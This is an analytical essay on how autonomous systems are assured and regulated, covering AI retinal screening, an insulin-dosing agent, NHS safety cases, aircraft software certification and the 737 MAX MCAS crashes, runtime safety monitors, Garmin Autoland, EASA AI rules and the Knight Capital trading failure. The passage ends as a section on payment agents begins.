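Among the 819 patients who could be fully analysed, IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After the planned statistical adjustments, its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) was 87.2 per cent and its specificity (the share of other patients it clears) was 90.7 per cent. It obtained usable images from 96.1 per cent of patients with a reference grading, although almost a quarter needed eye drops to widen their pupils.

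Abràmoff and colleagues report that both results exceeded preset targets of 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity. The formal test was easier to pass because it required only that the data rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8 per cent, so true sensitivity could be somewhat below the 85 per cent target.

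Working alone, IDx-DR missed about 13 in every 100 patients with the disease. Ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly missed more in earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, detecting only 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases by the same standard. IDx-DR also found all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease, although with so few patients the true miss rate for that form could still be as high as 17 per cent.

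### What a positive or negative result means

A patient wants to know how likely a result is to be right, and that depends on how common the disease is among the people screened. If the prevalence is *d*, the chance that a positive result is correct is

(sensitivity × *d*) ÷ [sensitivity × *d* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *d*)].

The prevalence of the disease in the trial was about 24 per cent. Partway through, the researchers began seeking out patients with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases, which raised the prevalence. Of the 500 analysed patients who joined without this selection, 97 (19 per cent) had the disease. The table applies the trial's accuracy to 1,000 patients with usable images at three levels of prevalence.

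| Prevalence | Correct referrals | Needless referrals | Missed cases | Correctly cleared | Chance a positive is right | Chance a negative is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 209 | 71 | 31 | 689 | 75% | 96% |
| 10% | 87 | 84 | 13 | 816 | 51% | 98% |
| 5% | 44 | 88 | 6 | 862 | 33% | 99% |

At 5 per cent prevalence, two out of three positive results are false alarms, even though the software is as accurate as before. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) reports almost this pattern for a different product, RetinaLyze, in Danish clinics. Only 19 of 336 images showed retinopathy, and 31 per cent of the positive results were correct, compared with 98 per cent of the negative results.

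A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist, who will find nothing to treat. A missed case is more serious because the patient goes home reassured for a year. The rule that patients who test negative should return after 12 months is therefore an important safeguard, but it protects only those who do.

### Results outside the trial

Poor photographs have been a much bigger problem in practice than they were in the trial. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, used IDx-DR on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre without widening their pupils. The software rejected the images of 438 patients, and another 133 had too few photographs to submit. Its sensitivity was 90.2 per cent among patients who received a result, but 52.7 per cent when all patients were counted.

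Those percentages imply that 313 patients had more than mild retinopathy. IDx-DR detected 165 of them, missed 18 and gave no result for the other 130. The risk to those 130 depends on whether the clinic refers them to an eye doctor. If it refers every patient without a result, the software saves fewer than half of the specialist examinations. The German centre left out the eye drops that were part of the trial's procedure, so its figures don't refute the trial, but they show that the safety of the service depends on this step, which a busy clinic may be tempted to skip.

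Accuracy also depends on how the disease is defined. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports a Dutch study in which IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91 per cent under one grading system and 68 per cent under another. An acceptance criterion of 85 per cent therefore means little unless it specifies the grading system.

The strongest argument for the device is that more patients get examined. In a randomised trial of young people with diabetes, 100 per cent of those offered autonomous AI at a clinic visit completed an eye examination, compared with 22 per cent of those referred to a specialist in the usual way, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*. At a completion rate of 22 per cent, even a perfectly accurate specialist would miss most of the disease.

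Screening prevents blindness only if patients who test positive get treatment. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) pooled six studies, two of them using IDx-DR, and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend a referral after AI screening, though it rated the evidence as low-certainty. Some clinics added reminders or scheduling calls, and two of the studies compared patients who knew they had an abnormal result with patients who had only a routine referral and so had much less reason to attend.

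Use has grown slowly, even though Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays for the test. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5 per cent of diabetic patients had AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023.

### Why the maker accepted liability

A family doctor usually can't check IDx-DR's diagnosis, because reading retinal photographs is a specialist's skill. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that makes it, has argued that the maker should therefore be responsible for the diagnosis. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, which he wrote with Tobey and Char, defines an autonomous system as one that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts this liability by contract, and Imaging Technology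 News reports that the company bought insurance to cover injured patients.

The reasoning is that whoever controls a decision should be responsible for it. A clinician answers for a decision made with assistive software because the clinician can overrule the software. The developer of an autonomous device chose its training data and its threshold for a positive result, and only the developer can correct a fault in either. The American Medical Association (AMA) also recommends that developers of autonomous AI accept liability and carry insurance, according to *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use*. Developers probably have a commercial motive too, since few doctors would buy a device that left them liable for mistakes in diagnoses they couldn't check.

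The principle has limits. According to *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, the maker is liable if the clinic used the device properly and for its approved purpose, and the clinic remains responsible for proper use. A clinic that failed to refer a patient with unusable photographs would probably be responsible for that failure. The maker's promise also would not cover a missed case of glaucoma, because IDx-DR does not screen for it.

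It is less clear what recourse a patient has if the device works exactly as tested but misses their retinopathy. Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, explain that a maker may breach its contract if the system doesn't meet the agreed specification, such as the one the FDA cleared. But a device with a sensitivity of 87 per cent is expected to miss some patients with the disease, so a single miss doesn't prove a breach. Unless the contract covers every harmful error, the patient might have to show that the maker was negligent in designing or testing the system.

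Saenz and colleagues, who include Abràmoff, add that makers may negotiate a cap on what they owe a hospital. They expect courts to favour doctors who follow a rigorously validated system, but accept that only lawsuits will settle the matter. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the IDx-DR arrangement "innovative but exceptional". The arrangement is still a much firmer commitment than Doctronic's original terms, which disclaimed all malpractice liability.

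### Insulin doses from a conversation

UpDoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had cleared its clinical AI platform. The matching federal record, FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), is six months older and classifies the product as a drug dose calculator. The FDA's documents describe a "Conversation Service" but never mention a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, a consultancy's analysis, assumes that the announcement and the record concern the same product. It points to a patent in which a language model handles the conversation and a clinical algorithm handles the dosing.

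UpDoc is for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician enters a treatment plan, which sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target, the rule for adjusting the dose and the response to particular symptoms. The patient then reports readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad. The FDA's clearance documents (2025) show what the software may do next without anyone's approval.

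| Situation | UpDoc's response |
|---|---|
| Glucose is above the target | Raises the dose under the plan's rule, at intervals of 3 to 10 days |
| Glucose is too low | Lowers the dose, daily if necessary; repeated cuts trigger a clinician's review |
| The patient reports a symptom that the plan covers | Changes the dose, or locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention |
| The patient reports any other symptom | Locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention |
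| A reading or symptom triggers a safety instruction | Tells the patient to eat something sweet, contact the clinician or get immediate help |

Each change is limited to 20 per cent unless the clinician chooses another figure, but increases compound. A dose of 20 units that rose by 20 per cent every three days would exceed 41 units after twelve days, so the maximum dose in the plan is the more important safeguard.

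UpDoc combines a lot of autonomy with very little agency, as Safin and Balta recommend. Its lock is also a better form of escalation than Doctronic's in one respect. UpDoc stops at any symptom the clinician did not list, whereas Doctronic's AI has to judge whether an answer is worrying. Both can fail if a patient does not mention a symptom.

The FDA cleared UpDoc as "substantially equivalent" to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator. Both fall under a regulation for calculators that predict lung function. The company submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests but did no clinical testing. Omitting clinical tests is reasonable for the arithmetic, since engineers can check a fixed formula thoroughly without patients. It is less convincing for the conversation, because d-Nav's users type in their readings or transfer them from a meter instead of speaking them. If UpDoc recorded a spoken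 glucose reading of 115 as 150, it would calculate the dose from the wrong number. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* states that representative users could operate the device safely, but it doesn't give the number of participants or an error rate.

Nayak and colleagues had already tested a forerunner of the product in a randomised trial at Stanford, reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023. The trial followed 32 adults with type 2 diabetes for eight weeks, half of them using a voice assistant that adjusted their insulin under a clinician's protocol. The median patient with the assistant reached the best dose in 15 days, while at least half of the comparison group had not reached it after 56 days. Thirteen of the 16 patients with the assistant brought their blood glucose under control, compared with 4 of the other 16. These large differences suggest that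 frequent small adjustments help, but 16 patients are far too few to show how often the assistant makes a dangerous mistake.

### Changing a device after clearance

Digital Diagnostics had to return to the FDA when it changed IDx-DR. A new user workflow needed a fresh submission with usability tests but no new clinical data, according to a record reproduced by Innolitics (2021). *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes another study the company ran, at eight primary care sites, for a version that works with a cheaper handheld camera.

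A predetermined change control plan lets a company get permission for some changes in advance. UpDoc's works like this:

1. The company lists the kinds of change it expects to make. UpDoc's list covers default settings and clinical definitions, new insulin products, additional dosing features, the user interface, and new ways of entering data.
2. It specifies the tests for each kind and the results they must achieve. Every automated software test must pass, and the dosing logic must remain deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose.
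3. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and clears both.
4. When the company wants to make a change, it confirms that the change is on the list, analyses the risks and runs the tests.
5. If the change passes, the company releases it, records it and informs users, without a new submission.
6. If the change falls outside the plan, the company assesses whether it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the company must apply again before selling the changed device.

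This is stricter than the arrangements for Waymo or Doctronic, neither of which needs approval for new software as such. Even so, UpDoc's list would allow substantial changes, including adding carbohydrate counting, which bases a dose on the content of a meal, and raising the highest dose that a clinician can enter. The company says in its summary that such features stay "within the cleared dosing logic", but a new way of calculating a dose is hard to describe as the old logic. An error in a deterministic formula could also recur every time the formula is used.

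This kind of plan is poorly suited to a language model that its supplier replaces. The company has to describe a change before making it, and it cannot describe a model that the supplier has not yet built. It may not control the date of the change either, because the supplier can withdraw the old version. Pass marks are also harder to set than for a dosing formula, which either gives the right answer or doesn't, because a language model may make a mistake in one conversation out of a thousand. A new model with that error rate would have a 74 per cent chance of passing 300 test conversations without a mistake. By the 3/*n* rule, the company would need about 3,000 conversations without a mistake to show that the rate was no higher than one in a thousand.

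UpDoc's published categories do not include replacing the model behind the conversation. Such a change would therefore fall under step six, where the company is the first to judge whether the FDA needs to see it. A better plan would lock the model version, treat any replacement as a listed change, and require a set number of recorded conversations with a maximum rate of misheard readings.

Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) describes the decision as a sign that the FDA favours AI agents with a narrow scope and preset clinical parameters. That is plausible, but the FDA assessed UpDoc as a dose calculator, and its documents set no general policy for generative or agentic devices. The AMA has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI in medicine. Under that approach, regulators would examine UpDoc's conversational function according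 to the harm a misheard reading could cause, whether or not the rest of the device resembles an older one.

### The hospital's own safety case

FDA clearance covers the product and leaves each clinic to use it properly. The German centre's unusable photographs show that proper use matters. England's National Health Service (NHS) covers both supply and use with two standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the supplier, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other organisation that deploys the software. The NHS treats both as mandatory, and they also cover many systems that are not medical devices.

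| | Supplier (DCB0129) | Hospital (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | A named clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in managing clinical risk | Its own clinical safety officer, with the same qualifications |
| Hazard log | Hazards that arise from the design and its intended use | Hazards that arise from local staffing, equipment and working practices |
| Clinical safety case | Argues that the product is safe enough to release | Argues that the product is safe enough to use in this hospital |
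| After a change | Reassesses the risks and updates the case | Does the same for its own setting |

For a retinal screening system, the supplier's log would include the risk that the software misses disease in a good photograph. The hospital's log should include the risk that nobody refers a patient whose photographs are unusable. If a supplier replaced the language model in a product like UpDoc, both organisations would have to consider how the change affected their arguments, whereas the FDA's process requires this only of the manufacturer.

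The standards are weaker on enforcement. The clinical safety officer works for the organisation whose safety case they approve, just as Waymo's reviewers work for Waymo. Unlike Britain's offshore rules, neither standard requires an outside assessor to accept the case before patients depend on the software.

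## Aircraft automation and the certification of machine learning

An English hospital can start using software based on its own safety case, but an aircraft maker needs a regulator's certificate before a new airliner can carry passengers. For software, the certificate depends on showing why each part of the program exists. Neural networks do not fit this method. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that the method can also fail with conventional code if engineers make a wrong assumption about the pilots.

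### From severity to lines of code

To certify an aircraft, engineers first assess what would happen if a function failed. They assign each failure to a severity class, which determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly they must develop any software that could cause it.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft and many deaths | One in a billion flight hours | A |
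| Hazardous | Serious injury to a few people, or a crew close to its limits | One in 10 million | B |
| Major | Reduced safety margins and more work for the crew | One in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | One in 1,000 | D |

The target for catastrophic failures comes from a rough calculation. When regulators set it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. If an airliner has a hundred possible catastrophic failures, the limit for each is a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

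Nobody can test an aircraft for that long. By the 3/*n* rule, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to reach that total. Independent backups solve much of the problem for hardware, as with the linen cart's scanner and bumper switch, but two copies of a program contain the same bugs.

DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for airborne software, therefore sets no failure rate for software. It asks for evidence of careful development instead, with 71 objectives at level A. Much of that evidence consists of traces between requirements and code. An invented example is a horn that warns pilots who are about to land with the wheels up:

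1. The aircraft must warn the crew if they descend below 800 feet with the wheels up.
2. The software must sound the horn when the height is below 800 feet and any wheel is not locked down.
3. A more detailed requirement specifies how often the program reads each sensor and what it does if a reading is missing.
4. A dozen lines of code carry this out.
5. Tests check each requirement, and engineers measure how much of the code the tests have exercised.

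A reviewer can start from a requirement and find the code and tests for it, or start from a line of code and check which requirement it serves. Developers must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement. At level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a decision depends on the aircraft's height and its wheels, for example, one pair of tests would vary only the height and another only the wheels.

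These practices leave little room for unintended behaviour, but they do not prove a failure rate of one in a billion. The main reason to trust them is the good record of airliners whose software developers followed them.

### Why learned behaviour has no trace

Suppose a manufacturer wants a neural network to find the runway in camera images and guide the landing. The code that runs the network is short, repetitive and easy to trace to its requirements, and processing a single photograph might execute every line. But the network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights learned in training, and no identifiable group of them implements a requirement such as "recognise a wet runway at dusk". If a reviewer asks why one weight is 0.37, the manufacturer can answer only that this value reduced the errors on the training images.

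In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking down requirements, and that a model's behaviour is inseparable from its data and training. Industry experts had reached a similar view by 2021 in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, an analysis of why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI.

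Without the trace, the safety argument has to rely more on testing, and testing falls far short. A million simulated landings without an error would support a claim that the failure rate is at most three in a million. Even if each landing counted as a full flight hour, that rate would be 3,000 times the target for a catastrophic failure. A manufacturer can instead give the network only jobs in which a failure would be less severe, or surround it with conventional safeguards. But limiting the network's jobs is safe only if the engineers have judged the severity correctly.

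### How Boeing misjudged MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a conventional function in the flight control computer of the 737 MAX and used no machine learning. It played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Much of the evidence about its design comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

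Boeing had mounted larger engines further forward and higher than on earlier 737s, so the nose tended to rise further when it was already high. MCAS pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It activated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) passed a threshold.

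The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it activated again five seconds later if the false reading persisted. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in Indonesia, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. Boeing had already built a version with more safeguards for a military tanker. It used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, with limited power, and the pilot could override it by pulling back on the stick.

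Boeing accepted a single sensor on the MAX because of how it had classified the hazard. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the American accident investigator, Boeing rated an unintended activation as "major" on the assumption that pilots would recognise it and correct it promptly. If Boeing had rated it "catastrophic", FAA guidance would have ruled out a design in which one failed part could cause it. (The FAA here is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft.)

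Boeing had pilots try the fault in a simulator, but its engineers simulated only the stabiliser movement, not the sensor failure that caused it. On the real flights, the same false reading also shook the captain's control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude. Boeing's documents gave the typical reaction time as about four seconds. But in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in its internal records for years and, according to the House Committee, never gave it to the FAA.

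In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The NTSB records that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and left it in the same class. The reassessment kept the assumption about how pilots would react. An international review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or some of its safety documents to describe the change.

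By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose employees checked compliance on the regulator's behalf. The FAA had kept the safety analysis of the stabiliser, but in December it delegated approval of that too. A year earlier, one of these Boeing employees had asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. Nobody passed the question on to the FAA, and no rule required them to.

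Boeing replies that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS and its wider operating range, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version in test flights. This is compatible with the international review's finding that the information had reached disconnected groups in fragments. The FAA's draft review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules.

MCAS issued the commands that its detailed design called for, so better tracing from requirements to code would not have saved these flights. The mistake was the assumption that crews would respond in time, and some invented numbers show how much depended on it. If a sensor sticks at a high reading once in 100,000 hours, and a crash follows whenever the crew responds too late, keeping crashes to one in a billion hours requires 9,999 crews out of 10,000 to respond in time. If one crew in ten responds too late,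 there will be a crash every million hours on average. Of the three crews whose flights the NTSB describes, only one kept control.

Assumptions about people therefore need evidence as much as claims about brakes do. For MCAS, suitable evidence would have come from a trial in which ordinary airline crews faced a failed sensor and all the resulting alarms. Boeing already had one defeater, the ten-second reaction, and had reason to look for others when it made MCAS four times as powerful. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed".

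### Limiting a controller that nobody can verify

Run-time assurance lets engineers use a learned controller without proving that it always behaves well. A conventionally built monitor checks each command before it takes effect and hands control to a simple backup if a safety limit is at risk.

A hypothetical survey drone must stay at least 30 metres above flat ground. Its backup needs half a second to take over and can then slow a descent by 2 metres per second every second.

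1. The drone is at 55 metres and descending at 8 metres per second. The learned controller proposes to descend at 10 metres per second.
2. The monitor works out what would happen if it allowed this and the backup then had to step in. The drone would lose 10 × 0.5 = 5 metres before the backup took over, and 10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 metres while levelling out.
3. The lowest point would be 25 metres, so the monitor rejects the command.
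4. The backup levels the drone from its present speed, which takes 4 + 16 = 20 metres. The drone stops descending at 35 metres.
5. Once the drone is flying level, the learned controller resumes.

The monitor accepts a command only if the backup could still keep the drone above 30 metres afterwards. A drone that starts in a recoverable position therefore stays in one, whatever the learned controller outputs. To support this claim, the engineers need evidence about the monitor, the backup and the physics, but not about the neural network.

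The guarantee is only as reliable as those three. In a strong downdraught, the drone might not slow its descent as quickly as the calculation assumes. If the altimeter reads 20 metres too high, the monitor will approve descents that break the limit. A false reading can also make a monitor intervene when it shouldn't. MCAS resembled a simple monitor of this kind. It took control when a measured angle passed a threshold, and its intervention created the hazard.

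Some safety requirements are also hard to write as limits. A minimum height can be set as a number, but no formula identifies the best airport for a passenger who is having a heart attack. An agent that renews prescriptions can have a maximum dose, as UpDoc does, but a dose below the maximum may still be wrong for the patient.

There may also be no safe fallback. A delivery robot can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. If its engine fails over mountains, every available path may break some limit. Two monitors can also conflict, for example if one orders a climb to avoid the ground while another orders a descent to avoid traffic. Engineers have to decide in advance which limit matters more and justify that decision with its own argument.

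### Autoland's first emergency

Garmin Autoland is a much more elaborate fallback, for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. It takes control, chooses an airport, alerts air traffic control to the emergency and lands. It is agentic, but it uses conventional automation and no language model.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, aboard a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. McMillin reports in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* that the cabin rapidly lost pressure after departure, which can make a crew lose consciousness. Autoland landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, according to Thurber (2025) in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*.

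Later accounts of the King Air landing agree that the pilots were conscious, although early reports said that the pilot had been incapacitated. According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* gives much the same account. The summary of AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* still says that the pilot was incapacitated, but an update to the article describes a conscious decision by the crew. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) quotes an FAA statement that the pilot had lost contact with controllers.

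One successful landing is very weak evidence of reliability. By the exact formula behind the 3/*n* rule, it is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent. The case for Autoland therefore has to rest on its certification and on what would happen if the aircraft didn't have it. If the only pilot is unconscious, a system that fails one time in a hundred is still far better than none. With two conscious pilots wearing oxygen masks, the comparison is much closer, and their ability to switch the system off matters more.

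Autoland has both high agency and high autonomy, a combination that Safin and Balta consider difficult. It is acceptable largely because it is so rarely used. Instruments can also detect an emergency such as a loss of cabin pressure, and the task ends definitively on a runway. An open-ended agent that decided for itself when to take over would be much harder to certify.

### Europe's rules for learned systems

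EASA classifies AI by how much the human still does.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decisions | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically, in cooperation with a person | Oversees it |
| 3 | Carries out operations by itself | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

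EASA's March 2024 concept paper covered levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of the next version, which adds level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It took comments on the draft until 12 August. These papers are guidance, but EASA already applies them to individual certification projects through special conditions.

Binding rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to its EASA page, the proposal responds to the requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and is meant to maintain the current level of safety. The consultation ran for three months, and the proposal is the first of two stages, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA's September 2026 conference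 paper still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not mention a second one.

Industry is writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to show manufacturers how to comply. A committee of the American body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE has worked on it since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EASA's September 2026 paper does not mention the standard. Covering reinforcement learning will take longer, since EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate report, due in June 2027, on what the standard leaves out.

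EASA wants evidence about training data, robustness and performance in use to partly replace the traces from requirements to code that ordinary software relies on. York's AMLAS method takes a similar approach. Such evidence can show that errors are less likely, but not that they happen less than once in a billion hours.

Early uses will therefore probably be at levels 1 and 2, where a person can correct the system. That makes the MCAS mistake easy to repeat, because a low severity rating may again depend on how quickly a busy pilot notices something wrong. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and advises regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

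### Blame for the nearest human

EASA also suggests asking who remains responsible when advanced automation acts. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

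Her aviation example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The Airbus flight computer normally overrides any command that would stall the aircraft, but without reliable airspeed readings it dropped this protection. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled.

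The design then made recovery harder. The two pilots' controls did not move together, so neither could feel that the other was steering the opposite way. When the angle of attack became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

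The French investigators listed equipment, training and the crew's responses among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot meets its standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, but certification doesn't cover how well the pilot and the autopilot work together. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has by definition worked correctly, so the failure can only be the pilot's. American rules reinforce this by making the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation. Yet pilots who mostly monitor automation get less practice at flying by hand, so they are less able to cope when the automation suddenly stops.

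The argument has limits, some of which Elish recognises. She accepts that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer overall, and that it is reasonable to hold people accountable because machines cannot answer to society. The Air France pilots also had the information and time to recover from a stall with a standard technique, so they deserved some of the blame. If operators could always blame the machine, they would have less reason to stay alert. Her evidence is also limited to a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, which cannot show how often the wrong person is blamed.

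Blame does not always fall on the operator. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry, when investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The 737 MAX is another counterexample, because the House Committee blamed Boeing and the FAA after obtaining an estimated 600,000 pages of records from them, the airlines and others. Without the internal emails and test results, investigators would have known much less about what Boeing's engineers had assumed years earlier than about what the pilots did in their last minutes.

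## Agents that trade and move money

Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a fault within seconds. Staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program, and one of their attempts made the problem worse. American rules already required brokers to put automatic limits between such programs and the market, but Knight's limits had gaps. These limits work well against software that trades too much, but are much less useful against a language-model agent that makes one ordinary-looking payment to the wrong person.

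### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight's order router, SMARS, was conventional software. It took a customer's order for shares, split it into smaller orders and sent these to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, reconstructed what went wrong in SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
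2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once it had completed a customer's order. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work.
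5. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold what the customers wanted.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight unintentionally ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares and owing $3.15 billion of other shares. It lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10 per cent, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

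Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails with the words "Power Peg disabled", but the messages weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. Their monitoring tool gave no alarms, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

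| Where it failed | What Knight had | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the code | No written procedure for this router | A second technician checking all eight servers |
| Orders leaving the router | No comparison with the orders coming in | A block on trades beyond what the customer ordered |
| Positions building up | A $2 million limit on the account, not connected to order entry | An automatic block at the limit |
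| Responding to the fault | No guidance on when to disconnect | A rule for cutting the router off from the market |

The third gap is the most striking, because a block at $2 million would have stopped the router almost immediately, before anyone had worked out what was wrong. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average.

### Limits that the broker controls

The SEC adopted its market access rule, 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that would put a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also block orders that exceed limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must control them directly, so a customer's trading software cannot switch them off. The broker must also review the controls at least once a year,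 and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

This approach suits fast automation because the check is simple arithmetic done before the order is sent. It works like the survey drone's monitor in the previous section, which needed no evidence about the neural network. A credit threshold stops an order the same way whether fixed code or a language model produced it, so the rule has needed little adjustment as trading software has changed.

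But the rule was in force on the day of the accident, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm's controls satisfied it. According to the SEC, they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 another part of the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data, and Knight fixed that problem without looking for similar ones elsewhere. The chief executive's certificate stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Critics found the same paper safety in the Nimrod case, and the legal duty to review and certify did not prevent it at Knight.

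Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule (SEC (2013)), without admitting or denying the findings. Its trading loss was nearly forty times as large. The risk of such a loss had already given the firm a much stronger reason than the fine to install better controls, but it had not installed them.

### One payment, from instruction to refund

A router like Knight's decides how to carry out an order, but a language-model agent that pays, borrows or invests for a customer may also decide whom to deal with, and it reads material written by strangers. The market for such agents could be large. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) cites research for the FCA suggesting that about a fifth of British adults may be likely to use AI that acts by itself within goals they set.

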